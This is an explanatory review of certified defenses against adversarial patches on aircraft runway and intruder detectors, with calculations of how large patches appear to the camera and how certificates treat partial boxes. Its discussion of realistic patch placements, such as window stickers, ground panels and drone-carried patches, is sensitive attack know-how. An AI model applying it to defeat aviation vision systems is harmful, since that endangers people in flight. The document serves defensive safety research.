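# Certified defenses against adversarial patches on runway and intruder detectors

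## Runway detectors, intruder detectors and the patch threat

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker designs to make a neural network produce a wrong output. Physically, it can be a sticker, a printed sheet or a painted surface in a camera's view. A certified defense is a way of building or running the network that comes with a proof that no patch from a stated set of sizes and positions can make the network fail on a given image. Researchers have developed these defenses mostly on everyday photographs. How far they could protect aircraft is an open question, particularly for the network that finds the runway during an approach and the one that finds other aircraft in flight.

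### Finding the runway

Airliners can already land automatically, but the equipment is expensive to install and maintain, and it reduces the number of landings an airport can handle per hour, as Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) explain in *LARD*, a public dataset of approach images. In good visibility, a pilot still has to see the runway. A camera and a runway detector could do part of that work, which would matter more if airliners flew with a single pilot.

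*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) uses a three-stage reference design in which the detector comes first. The detector receives the whole camera image and draws a bounding box, an upright rectangle, around the runway. Software then crops the image to that box, and the second stage looks for the runway's four corners inside the crop. The third stage uses ordinary geometry to compute the aircraft's position and attitude from the corners. A wrong box causes errors in the later stages because the second stage never receives the pixels outside it. The paper's dataset covers the approach from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold.

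Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) tested one such landing-guidance system, from the Swiss company Daedalean, in Florida over two flights and eighteen approaches. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, they report that it performed well and that they could explain its failures.

### Finding another aircraft

Larger aircraft avoid each other partly by using transponders, radio devices that reply with the aircraft's identity and altitude. Drones, balloons and light aircraft may have no working transponder, and radar is often too heavy and power-hungry for a small unmanned aircraft. *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) gives these reasons for a camera-based system.

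Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) describe the usual sequence from detection to avoidance in *AVOIDDS*, a simulated benchmark. The aircraft carrying the camera is the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. At each time step, the detector searches the image for an intruder, the system estimates the intruder's position, and a controller selects an advisory to climb, descend, or carry on. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) ran this sequence in real flight on a drone that processed two camera streams eight times a second and avoided intruders at closing speeds of up to 144 km/h.

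The problem is difficult because the intruder appears tiny for most of the time that matters. In one flight-test image from Ghosh and colleagues, its box is less than 15 pixels wide in a frame of 2448 by 2048 pixels. Their system tracked an intruder with a probability above 95% out to 700 m. The baseline detector of Smyers and colleagues found 98% of intruders within 150 m but only 82% of those beyond 500 m. In their simulated encounters, each aircraft flies at 60 to 70 m/s. At those speeds, a head-on pair closes 500 m in about four seconds.

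Motion gives an intruder detector limited help, because an aircraft on a collision course stays at nearly the same spot in the image and only grows. *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021) contains 55,521 images of this situation and describes it as a failure case for methods that look for differences between frames. The detector therefore relies heavily on the appearance of a few pixels, which a patch changes.

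### Boxes and scores

A detector outputs a list of boxes. Each box has four coordinates, a class label such as "runway", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The system discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold.

Researchers judge whether a detector's box is correct by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true runway box is 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 8,000 + 8,000 − 6,400 = 9,600, so the IoU is 0.67. The detector's box passes the common threshold of 0.5 but fails the stricter 0.75. It also misses a 20-pixel strip on the runway's left side, which may include two of the runway's corners.

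Two further scores count the errors. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that it finds. Take a test set with four runways, on which a detector produces five boxes. Ranked by confidence, they might look like this:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision down to this row | Recall down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
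| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the system keeps four boxes, and precision and recall are both 0.75. Average precision (AP) does not depend on a single threshold. It averages the precision when the detector reaches each successive true object, counting zero for any object it never finds. Here, AP is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69.

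Real detectors do much better on images without patches. Bougacha and colleagues trained a runway detector that reached an AP of 0.967 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 0.812 at 0.75, on airports kept out of training. The AVOIDDS baseline had a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.907. However, the same position error lowers IoU more for a small intruder than for a runway. A box shifted two pixels both horizontally and vertically has an IoU of 0.91 with the 100 by 80 runway box above, but only 0.41 with an intruder box of 15 by 6 pixels. Ghosh and colleagues avoid IoU for this reason when they match detections from one frame to the next.

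### The patch

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) state the patch attack formally in *ObjectSeeker*, a certified defense for object detectors. Let x be the clean image, and let r be a map of the same width and height that is 0 inside the patch region and 1 everywhere else. The attacked image is

x′ = x ⊙ r + x″ ⊙ (1 − r),

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x″ is any image the attacker likes. Outside the region x′ equals x; inside it the attacker has complete freedom. A set R lists the regions open to the attacker, for instance every square that covers 1% of the image, at every position.

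The better-known kind of adversarial example may change every pixel, but the distance between the clean and altered images must stay below a small bound, which Chen and Chu (2024) write as ε in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*. A patch changes few pixels but can change them by any amount, so people can see it. However, the attacker can put it in the scene with a printer or a paint roller and needs no access to the aircraft's computer.

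It is well established that such objects can fool real cameras on the road. A survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, cites stickers that make a detector miss a stop sign and a "dirty" patch on the road surface that disturbs lane detection. The road patch is perhaps the closest published example to a patch beside a runway, since in both cases a forward-looking camera views painted ground at a shallow angle. Chen and Chu describe an aerial experiment in which patches on the ground lowered a detector's scores for vehicles by 25% to 85%, depending on the vehicle and the conditions. The result makes an attack on a runway or intruder detector plausible, but it doesn't show how well one would work, because those cameras looked down at cars. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024)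 lists robustness to adversarial attacks as one of three open challenges for runway detection, along with the varying size of the runway in the image and the need for fast computation.

### Hiding attacks and phantom attacks

A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there. In the small example above, hiding the runway detected with confidence 0.60 would lower recall from 0.75 to 0.50. A phantom attack makes the detector report an object that is not there, and one confident phantom would lower precision from 0.75 to 0.60. A patch can also cause both errors by shifting a box so far that it no longer counts as correct. The detector then misses the true runway, and the shifted box counts as a false detection.

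On approach, a hiding attack would leave the corner stage without input, and guidance would stop. If the system announces this in time, a pilot can take over or go around. A phantom attack seems more dangerous. If the detector draws its box around a taxiway or road, and the later stages find four plausible corners in it, the aircraft receives a wrong position that looks valid. Balduzzi and colleagues did not have attackers in mind, but their hazard analysis traces the causes of both lost and erroneous landing guidance that the system fails to indicate.

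In an encounter, Kapoor and colleagues steer their drone with a control barrier function, a rule that changes the flight command whenever the current course would break the minimum separation. The rule has a mathematical safety guarantee, but it is active only while the camera system supplies an intruder's position. A patch that hides the intruder would therefore remove the guarantee, and the controller would not detect the loss.

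For the AVOIDDS simulations, Smyers and colleagues built 8,640 encounters that would all end in a near mid-air collision (less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment) if neither aircraft manoeuvred. With the baseline detector running, 14.3% still ended in one. They didn't simulate patches, but given this design, a patch that hid the intruder throughout would raise the figure to 100%. A phantom intruder would cause a needless climb or descent, which is a nuisance in empty sky and a hazard near other traffic or the ground. Frequent false alerts would also give crews a reason to distrust the system.

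Both kinds of system have parts that correct ordinary mistakes. AirTrack runs a second network over each detection to reject false ones, and trackers can keep following a target when the detector misses it for a frame. These parts may well make an attack harder, but the second network also receives the patch's pixels, and a painted patch remains after that frame.

### What a certificate claims

Researchers usually test a defense by attacking it, but a defense that withstands those attacks may still fail against a stronger one. Testing every possible patch is infeasible, because even a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, with three colour channels of 256 levels each, has 256³⁰⁰ possible contents, a number with more than 700 digits.

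A patch certificate guarantees that the defended network gives the right answer for every attacked image in a stated set. In the notation of the survey by Xiang and colleagues, F*(x′) = O(x) for every x′ in the set, where F* is the defended network and O(x) is the right answer for the clean image x. Because the set includes every possible patch content, the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defense works.

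Such a proof is possible because a defense can be designed to make the patch's content irrelevant. If the system blacks out a region that contains the whole patch, the remaining image is the same whatever the patch shows, so one run of the detector covers every possible content. That leaves only the patch's possible positions to check, and there are finitely many. A 50 by 50 pixel patch has about 5.8 million possible positions in a 2448 by 2448 pixel image, and a good defense can handle many of them together.

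Three families of defense bring this about in different ways:

- With small receptive fields, the network computes each of its internal features from a small region of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a limited number of them.
- Derandomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of the image, each showing only a small part such as a narrow band, and takes a vote that the few copies containing the patch cannot overturn.
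- Masking covers parts of the image in turn and runs an ordinary detector on what is left, with the masks arranged so that at least one of them removes the whole patch.

The survey by Xiang and colleagues classifies the defenses a little differently. It counts derandomized smoothing among the small-receptive-field defenses and adds a category for bound propagation, which calculates how far a patch could push the activations in each layer of the network. Only one of the survey's 17 defenses uses bound propagation, and the technique can't be used for the aircraft tasks because it does not scale to high-resolution images.

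A certificate also holds for only one image and one stated set of attacks, so it may not cover a second patch or a larger one. The certification procedure of Xiang and colleagues needs the object's true box, which is known on a labelled test set but not in flight. Its result is the share of test objects for which the proof succeeds, under a rule for "found" that is looser than IoU. AirTrack's network takes in two successive frames, so a patch on an intruder would appear in both, and a certificate would have to cover both regions. The only two object-detection defenses in the survey, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, certify against hiding attacks, which are the greater danger in an encounter but probably not on approach.

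No one appears to have published a patch certificate measured on a runway detector or an intruder detector. The certified results come from ordinary photographs, such as the everyday scenes in VOC and COCO and the street images taken from a car in KITTI, all three of which were used for ObjectSeeker. The patch sizes, certified shares and computing times given for aircraft in the following sections are calculated from those results and the geometry of an approach or an encounter. Whether a result from photographs applies to aircraft at all depends on how large the patch looks to the aircraft's camera, which changes with every second of flight.

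## How large a patch looks to the aircraft's camera

Researchers measure patches in three ways, and the numbers for the same patch can differ by several orders of magnitude. Physical size, in metres, is the size of what the attacker has to print, paint or carry. Image fraction is the patch's area in the image divided by the area of the whole image that the defense receives. Object fraction is the same patch area divided by the area of the object's bounding box.

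Patch certificates usually give patch size as an image fraction, often 1%, while papers about attacks tend to use the other two measures. For example, in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) attack detectors that look for aircraft from above and fix the object fraction r. If the target's box is w by h pixels, their patch is a square with a side of √(r·w·h) pixels, so it scales with the target. Comparing a certificate with an attack on a runway or an intruder requires converting between the three measures, and the conversion depends on distance and viewing angle.

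### From metres to pixels

In the pinhole model, the simplest model of a camera, a point that lies a distance d ahead of the camera and x to one side appears f·x/d pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. The focal length is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the angle of view. For a camera with 2448 by 2448 pixels and a 60-degree view, it is 1,224 / tan 30° ≈ 2,120 pixels.

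Now take a flat runway of width w and length L, and an aircraft at height h on the extended centreline. If the near end is a distance d away, its width in the image is

f·w/d.

A point on the ground at distance d appears f·h/d pixels below the horizon, and the far end of the runway, at distance d + L, appears f·h/(d + L) below it. The vertical extent of the runway is the difference:

f·h·(1/d − 1/(d + L)).

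In the example approach, the runway is 45 m wide and 3,000 m long. The aircraft descends at 3 degrees towards the aiming point, a marking 300 m past the threshold (the line at the start of the runway), so its height at a distance d before the threshold is (d + 300)·tan 3°. At 1 nautical mile (1,852 m) before the threshold, the height is 113 m. In the image, the near end of the runway is 2,120 × 45 / 1,852 ≈ 52 pixels wide, and the whole runway is 2,120 × 113 × (1/1,852 − 1/4,852) ≈ 80 pixels tall.

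The table gives the same calculation for three distances before the threshold. It also includes a flat 10 by 10 m panel that an attacker has laid on the runway just past the threshold.

| Distance | Runway box (pixels) | Share of image | Panel (pixels) | Panel's object fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nautical miles | 17 × 41 | 0.012% | 3.8 × 0.2 | 0.11% |
| 1 nautical mile | 52 × 80 | 0.07% | 11 × 0.7 | 0.19% |
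| 0.3 nautical miles | 172 × 144 | 0.41% | 38 × 3 | 0.47% |

These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume level wings and a camera pointed at the horizon. Tilting the camera 5 degrees down changes the box dimensions by less than 1%.

A square that covers 1% of this image is 245 pixels wide. It can hide the entire runway at all three distances, and it can go on doing so until the aircraft is about 390 m from the threshold. No detector can find a runway of which no pixel is left, so no defense can certify runway detection against a 1% patch on the full image for nearly the whole approach. (A system could still guess the runway's position from its surroundings or from earlier frames, but that is a different task.)

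The 100-square-metre panel would be hard to lay on a runway unnoticed, yet at 1 nautical mile it is less than a pixel high. The camera views the ground at a shallow angle, so a metre along the runway covers about a sixteenth as many pixels as a metre across it. An upright screen of the same size beside the runway would measure 11 by 11 pixels. Patches on walls, vehicles or billboards near an airport therefore deserve more attention than their physical size suggests.

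Even a patch smaller than a pixel can affect the image. The panel measures 11 by 0.7 pixels, but it may straddle pixel boundaries and so affect up to 13 columns and two rows, or 26 pixels. The attacker only partly controls these pixels, because each one mixes light from the panel with light from the runway around it. A certificate covers an attacker who fully controls every pixel in the region, so it remains valid if the region includes all 26. Lens blur spreads the patch's light a little further, and a careful user would add a margin for that.

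### Runway sizes in the public datasets

LARD's images measure 2448 by 2648 pixels, and Ducoffe and colleagues expect users to crop 300 pixels from the top and the bottom to remove a watermark. The vast majority of runway boxes are larger than 25 by 25 pixels, and only a few are very large. The smallest box in the example covers about 700 square pixels, just above the 625 of a 25 by 25 box.

LARD measures distance from the aiming point and covers 3 to 0.08 nautical miles, while the example measures from the threshold. At 3 nautical miles, switching to the aiming point only enlarges the box from 17 by 41 pixels to 18 by 43. The difference matters much more at 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) from the aiming point, where the aircraft is only 256 m from the threshold and the runway is 373 pixels wide. Below 0.16 nautical miles, the aircraft is already over the runway.

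The example's box at 3 nautical miles is also 2.4 times as high as it is wide, whereas most LARD boxes are between 0.5 and 1.5 times as high as they are wide. This is probably mainly because the example aircraft flies exactly on the centreline with its wings level. If it were three degrees to one side, it would view the runway at a slant, and the upright box would grow to 53 by 41 pixels. If it were on the centreline but banked 30 degrees, the box would be about 33 by 43 pixels. The runway itself covers about the same number of pixels in each case, so a patch's object fraction can fall to a half or a third of its value without any change in the patch or in the amount of runway it hides.

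LARD's size statistics describe the dataset better than they describe real approaches. In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) define the conditions in which a runway detector must work, including a "generic landing approach cone" of allowed positions and attitudes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that only 7,868 of 12,212 LARD training images (about 64%) met such conditions.

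LARD 2.0 has smaller images, 1024 by 1024 pixels, but the sample scenario that Bougacha and colleagues print has the same 60-degree view as the example camera. The lower pixel count reduces detail but does not change image fractions, which depend only on the angle of view. By calculation, the example runway would measure 7 by 16 pixels in this format at 6,000 m and 143 by 89 at 280 m, the two ends of the dataset's range. At 280 m, its box covers 1.2% of the image. The runway is larger than a 1% patch only in the last 110 m of that range, from 390 m to 280 m, which the aircraft flies in less than two seconds at an assumed approach speed of 70 m/s.

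### How small an intruder is

Both dimensions of an intruder in flight follow the simpler formula f·w/d, because it does not lie flat on the ground. A light single-engine aeroplane seen from the front is roughly 11 m wide and 2.7 m high. In the example camera, an intruder of that size measures 23 by 6 pixels at 1,000 m (0.002% of the image) and 78 by 19 pixels at 300 m (0.025%). It would fill 1% of the image only at 47 m, about a third of a second before a head-on collision between two aircraft flying at 65 m/s each.

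The largest public collection of such images is Amazon's *Airborne Object Tracking Dataset*, with more than 5.9 million greyscale frames from 4,943 flight sequences. Its camera resembles the example camera. According to the dataset's competition page, AIcrowd's *airborne object tracking challenge*, each frame has 2448 by 2048 pixels and covers 67.8 by 56.8 degrees. That averages 0.48 milliradians per pixel, so one pixel spans about half a metre at 1,000 m.

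Objects in the dataset cover 0.01% of the image on average, and their areas range from 4 to 1,000 pixels. In half of the measurements for planned encounters, the other aircraft is between 600 and 2,000 m away. The competition scored detection on aircraft within 700 m, and a system normally had to track an aircraft for three seconds before it came within 300 m. The example intruder is 33 by 8 pixels at 700 m, so a defense would have to work on objects this small.

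| | Image (pixels) | View | Distances | Object size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example camera, runway | 2448 × 2448 | 60° × 60° | 5,556 to 556 m before the threshold | 17 × 41 to 172 × 144 pixels (calculated) |
| LARD | 2448 × 2648 | the user's choice | 3 to 0.08 nautical miles from the aiming point | mostly over 25 × 25 pixels |
| LARD 2.0 | 1024 × 1024 | 60° × 60° in the sample scenario | 6,000 to 280 m before the threshold | 7 × 16 to 143 × 89 pixels for the example runway (calculated) |
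| Example camera, intruder | 2448 × 2448 | 60° × 60° | 1,000 and 300 m | 23 × 6 and 78 × 19 pixels (calculated) |
| Airborne Object Tracking | 2448 × 2048 | 67.8° × 56.8° | middle half from 600 to 2,000 m | 4 to 1,000 pixels in area |

Object fraction becomes unreliable for the smallest of these objects because it partly reflects a labelling convention. The people who labelled the dataset could not draw tight boxes around these objects, so they used circles with a radius of 3 or 8 pixels. In the sample label that AIcrowd prints, an aeroplane at 1,366 m has a box of 6 by 6 pixels, although a wingspan of 11 m would cover about 17 pixels at that distance.

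### Where an attacker can put a patch

A square patch with side s that faces the camera at a distance z covers 0.75·(s/z)² of an image with a 60-degree view. To cover 1% of the image, its side must be about 11.5% of its distance, which is 1.2 m at 10 m and 214 m at 1 nautical mile.

A patch on the ground has to be larger still, because the camera sees it at a shallow angle. When the aircraft is 1 nautical mile from the threshold, an attacker would have to cover a strip of ground 1.2 km long and up to 214 m wide to fill a square directly below the threshold that takes up 1% of the image.

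Printed patches have worked on cameras that look down from nearby. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put sheets of 1.19 by 0.84 m on car roofs and strips of 3.2 by 0.2 m around cars, and filmed the cars from heights of about 40 and 60 m. From 40 m, the roof sheets lowered the detector's average objectness score, its confidence that an object is present, to between 20% and 34% of normal. The strips lowered it less, to 43% in one test and 75% in another, although they had lowered it more than the roof sheets in simulation. But from 1 nautical mile away, a roof sheet on a runway threshold would be only 1.4 pixels wide and 0.06 pixels high. To look as large from there as it does from 40 m above, the sheet would have to measure about 55 by 980 m.

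A ground patch is an even weaker threat to an intruder detector, because it can overlap the intruder's box only when the intruder appears against the ground. In the Airborne Object Tracking dataset, 19% of targets appear against the ground and 80% are above the horizon. The attacker would also have to know in advance which piece of ground will be behind the intruder.

Paint or a sticker on the intruder avoids this difficulty because it moves with the intruder. Its image fraction can never exceed that of the intruder, which is 0.025% at 300 m, but its object fraction stays the same at every distance as long as the intruder keeps its orientation. A square metre on the nose covers 3.4% of the example intruder's box both at 1,000 m, where the patch is 2 pixels wide, and at 300 m, where it is 7 pixels wide. For this placement, a certificate based on object fraction would be far more useful than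 one based on 1% of the frame. An attacker would need the cooperation of the intruder's owner or access to the intruder on the ground, which the operator of a hostile drone already has.

Only patches on or near the camera readily reach 1% of the frame. A 12 cm square is enough at 1 m from the camera, and a fingernail-sized sticker would be enough on a window a few centimetres in front of the lens. At such short distances the patch is out of focus and affects a larger region than the pinhole formula predicts. Lian and colleagues cite an earlier attack of this type on road vehicles, in which a translucent sticker on the camera lens stopped a driving system from detecting traffic signs. The attacker needs to touch the aircraft, but the patch then stays in view for the whole flight.

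Another drone can also carry the patch. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed this attack on a very small drone that follows a person. The victim's network estimates the person's position from images of 160 by 96 pixels, and the attacker computes both what the patch should show and where in the image it should appear. The attacking drone can hold the patch at that spot by moving relative to the victim. This first paper tested the attack only on recorded images.

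Later the same year, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, tested the attack in flight with two printed patches. The attacker tried to pull the victim drone along a chosen curve. The victim's average distance from that curve was 0.57 m with only a person in the room, 0.47 m with only the attacker, and 0.34 m with both. These differences are small relative to the standard deviations, which all exceed 0.2 m, and the researchers attribute part of the last result to the path the person happened to take. The flights show that a carried patch can distract a real drone from its task, but they are much weaker evidence that it can control the drone precisely.

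This probably would not work against a faster aircraft. In these tests, the patch's drag already kept the attacking drone from moving quickly. A panel 1 m wide has to be within 8.7 m of the example camera to cover 1% of its frame. A drone carrying the panel ahead of an aircraft at 70 m/s would have to overcome roughly 3,500 newtons of drag on the panel, about the weight of 360 kg. If the drone hovered in the aircraft's path instead, the panel would be within that distance for an eighth of a second, or about one frame at ten frames per second. Small drones that hover or fly slowly are more exposed to this attack. For an airliner on approach, the sticker on the window seems a more realistic way to cover 1% of the frame.

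### Cropping the image

A patch that covers 1% of the full frame can hide the whole runway. An obvious remedy is to crop the image given to the defense, so that the patch and the object keep the same number of pixels but fill a larger fraction of the image. Shrinking the whole frame doesn't change these fractions, because the patch and the object shrink with it.

The example crop is a window of 256 by 256 pixels, about 1.1% of the full frame. Cropping multiplies the fraction of the image that each object inside the window fills by 91. At 1 nautical mile, the runway box fills 6% of the crop, compared with 0.07% of the frame. A patch covering 1% of the crop is only 26 pixels wide and covers at most 16% of the runway box. The rest of the runway stays visible, so a defense still has part of it to use. A patch outside the crop has no effect on the result.

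This patch is still large on the ground. If its lower edge lies on the threshold, it is 22 m wide there and extends about 460 m along the runway. If the patch lies just before the threshold, it is about 310 m long. A patch that an attacker paints would therefore be well within the size covered by a 1% certificate at this distance.

As the aircraft gets closer, the shape of the patch starts to matter. Certificates usually cover square patches, but a panel on the ground looks like a thin horizontal strip. At 0.3 nautical miles, the 10 m panel from the table is 38 pixels wide and 3 high. It fills less than 0.2% of the crop, but the smallest square that is sure to contain every pixel it touches is 40 pixels wide and fills 2.4%. A certificate for squares of up to 1% of the crop no longer covers this panel once the aircraft is within about 830 m of the threshold. A defense could also certify against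 wide, low rectangles, which match the shape of a ground patch much better.

A crop of fixed size also suits only part of the approach. At 3 nautical miles, the runway is 17 pixels wide, so a 26-pixel patch covers its full width and 62% of its box. At 0.3 nautical miles, the same patch covers less than 3% of the box. A crop that grows with the runway would keep these proportions steadier. For the runway to fill 6% of the crop at both distances, the crop would have to be about 106 pixels wide at 3 nautical miles and 630 at 0.3. A patch covering 1% of the crop would then be 11 pixels wide at the longer distance and 63 at the shorter. The certificate would become stricter in metres at long range, where the attacker's patches also cover fewer pixels.

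### What the crop depends on

A certificate for a crop is valid only for the pixels in that crop. If the crop does not contain the runway, the aircraft has no guidance even if the proof is correct, so the defense is only as trustworthy as whatever selects the crop.

In the three-stage design of LARD 2.0, the first detector chooses the crop. Cappi and colleagues require its box to contain the complete runway plus a margin on each side. The first detector works on the full frame, and a patch that fools it also moves the crop, so a certified second stage behind an uncertified first stage provides little protection. Certifying the first stage against 1% patches isn't possible for the reason already given, though it may be possible against much smaller ones.

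Without a detector, the general geometry of landings narrows the search only slightly. In the approach cone of Cappi and colleagues, the nose can point up to 10 degrees away from the runway's heading and the aircraft can be up to 4 degrees to one side, so the runway can appear up to 14 degrees from the centre of the image in either direction. In the example camera, this range covers a band about 1,060 pixels wide, four times the width of the example crop.

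For a tighter window, the system needs a measured position and attitude, for example from satellite and inertial navigation, and a database of runway coordinates. The measurements must be more accurate closer to the runway. At 1 nautical mile, the example runway has a margin of about 102 pixels on each side of the crop, which allows a heading error of 2.8 degrees or a sideways position error of 89 m. At 0.3 nautical miles, the margin is only 42 pixels, which allows 1.1 degrees or 11 m. Both errors use up the same margin, as does any bank or offset that widens the box.

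Using navigation data to place the crop somewhat weakens the case for a camera, because part of a vision system's appeal is that it could detect errors in those data. It can't do this if the error is large enough to leave the runway outside the crop. An attacker who can falsify the satellite signal could also shift the crop without using a patch. However, for most of the approach the crop needs the runway's position only to within tens of metres, and the corner stage can then refine it, so navigation data too coarse for landing may still be good enough for cropping.

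### Tiling the sky

An intruder detector can't rely on a database of positions, because the aircraft it is most needed for are those that do not transmit theirs. It can still use small images by cutting the whole frame into overlapping tiles and processing each one. This avoids having to trust a separate step to choose the right window.

The tiles must overlap by at least the size of the largest intruder they are meant to detect. Otherwise, no tile would contain all of an intruder that lies on a boundary. For the example intruder at 300 m, an overlap of 78 pixels is enough. The overlap is needed in both directions because a banked aircraft can be nearly as tall in the image as it is wide when level. The frame then needs 14 by 14 tiles of 256 pixels, 196 in total, and each one adds to the computing time. Leaving out the ground would reduce the number of tiles, but it would also miss the fifth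 of targets in the Airborne Object Tracking dataset that are on or below the horizon.

With this layout, a patch 26 pixels wide touches at most four tiles and cannot change the results of the other 192. One certified tile that contains the whole intruder is enough to guard against a hiding attack. Phantom attacks are harder to rule out, because a false detection in any of the four affected tiles reaches the pilot or the avoidance controller. The untouched tiles can also produce ordinary false alerts, and 196 tiles create many more chances for these than a single image does.

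Tiling helps less with intruders than cropping does with runways. At 300 m, the example intruder fills 2.3% of a tile, and a 1% patch covers about a third of it. At 1,000 m, the intruder fills 0.2%, and the patch hides it completely. For the intruder to fill 6% of a tile at that distance, the tiles would have to be 46 pixels wide, and the frame would need about 12,000 of them. Using a smaller patch in the stated set is more practical than shrinking the tiles. At 300 m, the square metre of paint on the intruder's nose fits within a 9 by 9 pixel square, about 0.12% of a 256-pixel tile, so a certificate for patches one-eighth the usual 1% size would cover it.

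## What counts as a certified detection

Published patch certificates for object detectors accept many boxes that would fail the usual IoU threshold. Runway and intruder detection differ in how loose a criterion they can tolerate.

### Coverage and certified recall

Xiang and colleagues base their certificate on intersection over area (IoA), the share of the true box that the detector's box covers:

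IoA = (area the two boxes share) / (area of the true box).

If the two boxes have different class labels, the IoA is zero. A detection counts when its IoA is greater than a threshold T.

At 1 nautical mile, the example runway's box is 52 by 80 pixels. If the detector's box is the same size but 13 pixels too far to the right, it covers three quarters of the runway's box, so the IoA is 0.75 and the IoU is 0.60. Enlarging the detector's box can lower the IoU but never the IoA. A box twice as wide and high that contains the runway's box has an IoA of 1 and an IoU of 0.25.

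Certified recall is the share of labelled objects for which the proof succeeds. The proof succeeds if, for every patch region in the set R, the procedure finds a masked image in which the patch is completely covered and the detector still draws a good enough box. Certified recall rises with clean recall, so Xiang and colleagues report it at a fixed clean recall, such as 0.8 for VOC.

Their main results use T = 0, which means that any overlap counts. This allows a fair comparison with *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), the first certified defense against hiding attacks on object detectors. On the KITTI street images, certified recall for distant patches reaches 82%, which is higher than the clean recall of 80%. This happens because some boxes fit too poorly to pass the IoU test on clean images but still overlap the object, so they pass at T = 0.

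### An alert or a box

Xiang and colleagues classify guarantees by whether the defense may raise an alert instead of returning a box, and by whether the guarantee concerns IoA or IoU. This gives four combinations:

| | IoA guarantee | IoU guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| May raise an alert | DetectorGuard | none listed |
| Must return a box | ObjectSeeker | a variant of ObjectSeeker, for distant patches only |

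The IoU guarantee is stronger than the IoA guarantee, because a box's IoA is always at least as high as its IoU. ObjectSeeker can also certify the class label, which DetectorGuard can't, but this makes no difference to a detector whose only class is "runway".

Xiang and colleagues show that, for IoA, defenses with and without alerts can certify the same objects. A defense that always returns a box is an alert defense that never raises an alert. An alert defense can also replace each alert with one box per class, each covering the whole image. Each box has an IoA of 1 with every object of its class, so the guarantee still holds. This replacement doesn't work for IoU, because a box that large has a low IoU with any object of ordinary size.

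A whole-image box is useless to a landing system. At 1 nautical mile, its IoU with the example runway is 0.0007. Cropping the frame to this box removes nothing, so the corner stage still receives the patch. If that stage shrinks its input to 256 by 256 pixels, the runway measures about 5 by 8 pixels, and a one-pixel error in a corner's position corresponds to about 8 m at the threshold. If navigation data have already placed a crop, a box around the whole crop adds no information about where the runway is.

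An alert is much more useful here, since the pilot can take over or go around. But it also makes the task easier for an attacker who only wants to interrupt landings, because a patch that triggers the alert is enough, and the certificate counts this as a success for the defense. Xiang and Mittal consider alerts useful in cars, where the driver can take back control, but they prefer correct predictions without alerts. The difference matters more for unmanned aircraft, which have no pilot on board to take over.

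### Keeping the runway's corners

At T = 0, a box that covers only the leftmost column of the runway's pixels passes, with an IoA of 0.02. It contains one of the runway's four corners, which is too few to determine a reliable position.

Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, set a much stricter requirement. The box must enclose the whole runway, so its IoA must be exactly 1, because the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. The box must also fit closely enough to reach a chosen IoU, because a loose crop makes the corner positions less accurate. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the box can have at most twice the area of the runway's box, for example 74 by 113 pixels at 1 nautical mile. (They use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to enlarge boxes until most of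 them enclose the runway. It does not provide a patch certificate.)

A box that leaves out only the bottom row of the runway's pixels has an IoA of 0.99 but still cuts off both near corners. The margin that Cappi and colleagues already require around the box would recover a missing row. So T can be below 1, as long as any strip the box may miss fits within the margin.

ObjectSeeker can't certify coverage this high at its default setting. To remove duplicates, it discards a box found on a masked image if a box from the unmasked image covers more than 60% of it. An attacker can therefore remove a correct box by creating one on the unmasked image that covers just over 60% of it. Because the proof allows for this attack, the guaranteed IoA calculated from its formula can never exceed 0.6, even if the box from the masked image is perfect. Raising the 60% limit would raise the guarantee, but it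 would also leave more duplicate boxes in the output and lower precision. The IoU variant has a similar limit of 0.8.

A larger margin could make up for the missing 40%. If the system extended every box by two thirds of its width on each side, and by two thirds of its height at the top and bottom, a box with an IoA of 0.6 would always grow to enclose the runway. A box that was already correct would grow from 52 by 80 to 121 by 187 pixels. It would still fit in the example crop, but it would have 5.4 times the area of the runway's box and fail the closeness requirement. The larger margin also works only if the proof succeeds at nearly 0.6. When the patch may overlap the object, certified recall falls quickly as T rises, because the patch can cover the middle of the object and leave the detector only a part at the edge.

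### A partial box around an intruder

Xiang and Mittal justify partial boxes with the example of a car, which can make the right decision even if it detects only part of a pedestrian. Xiang and colleagues say T should depend on the application. They suggest T = 0 may be enough for counting objects, while a robot that must steer around large obstacles may need a higher value.

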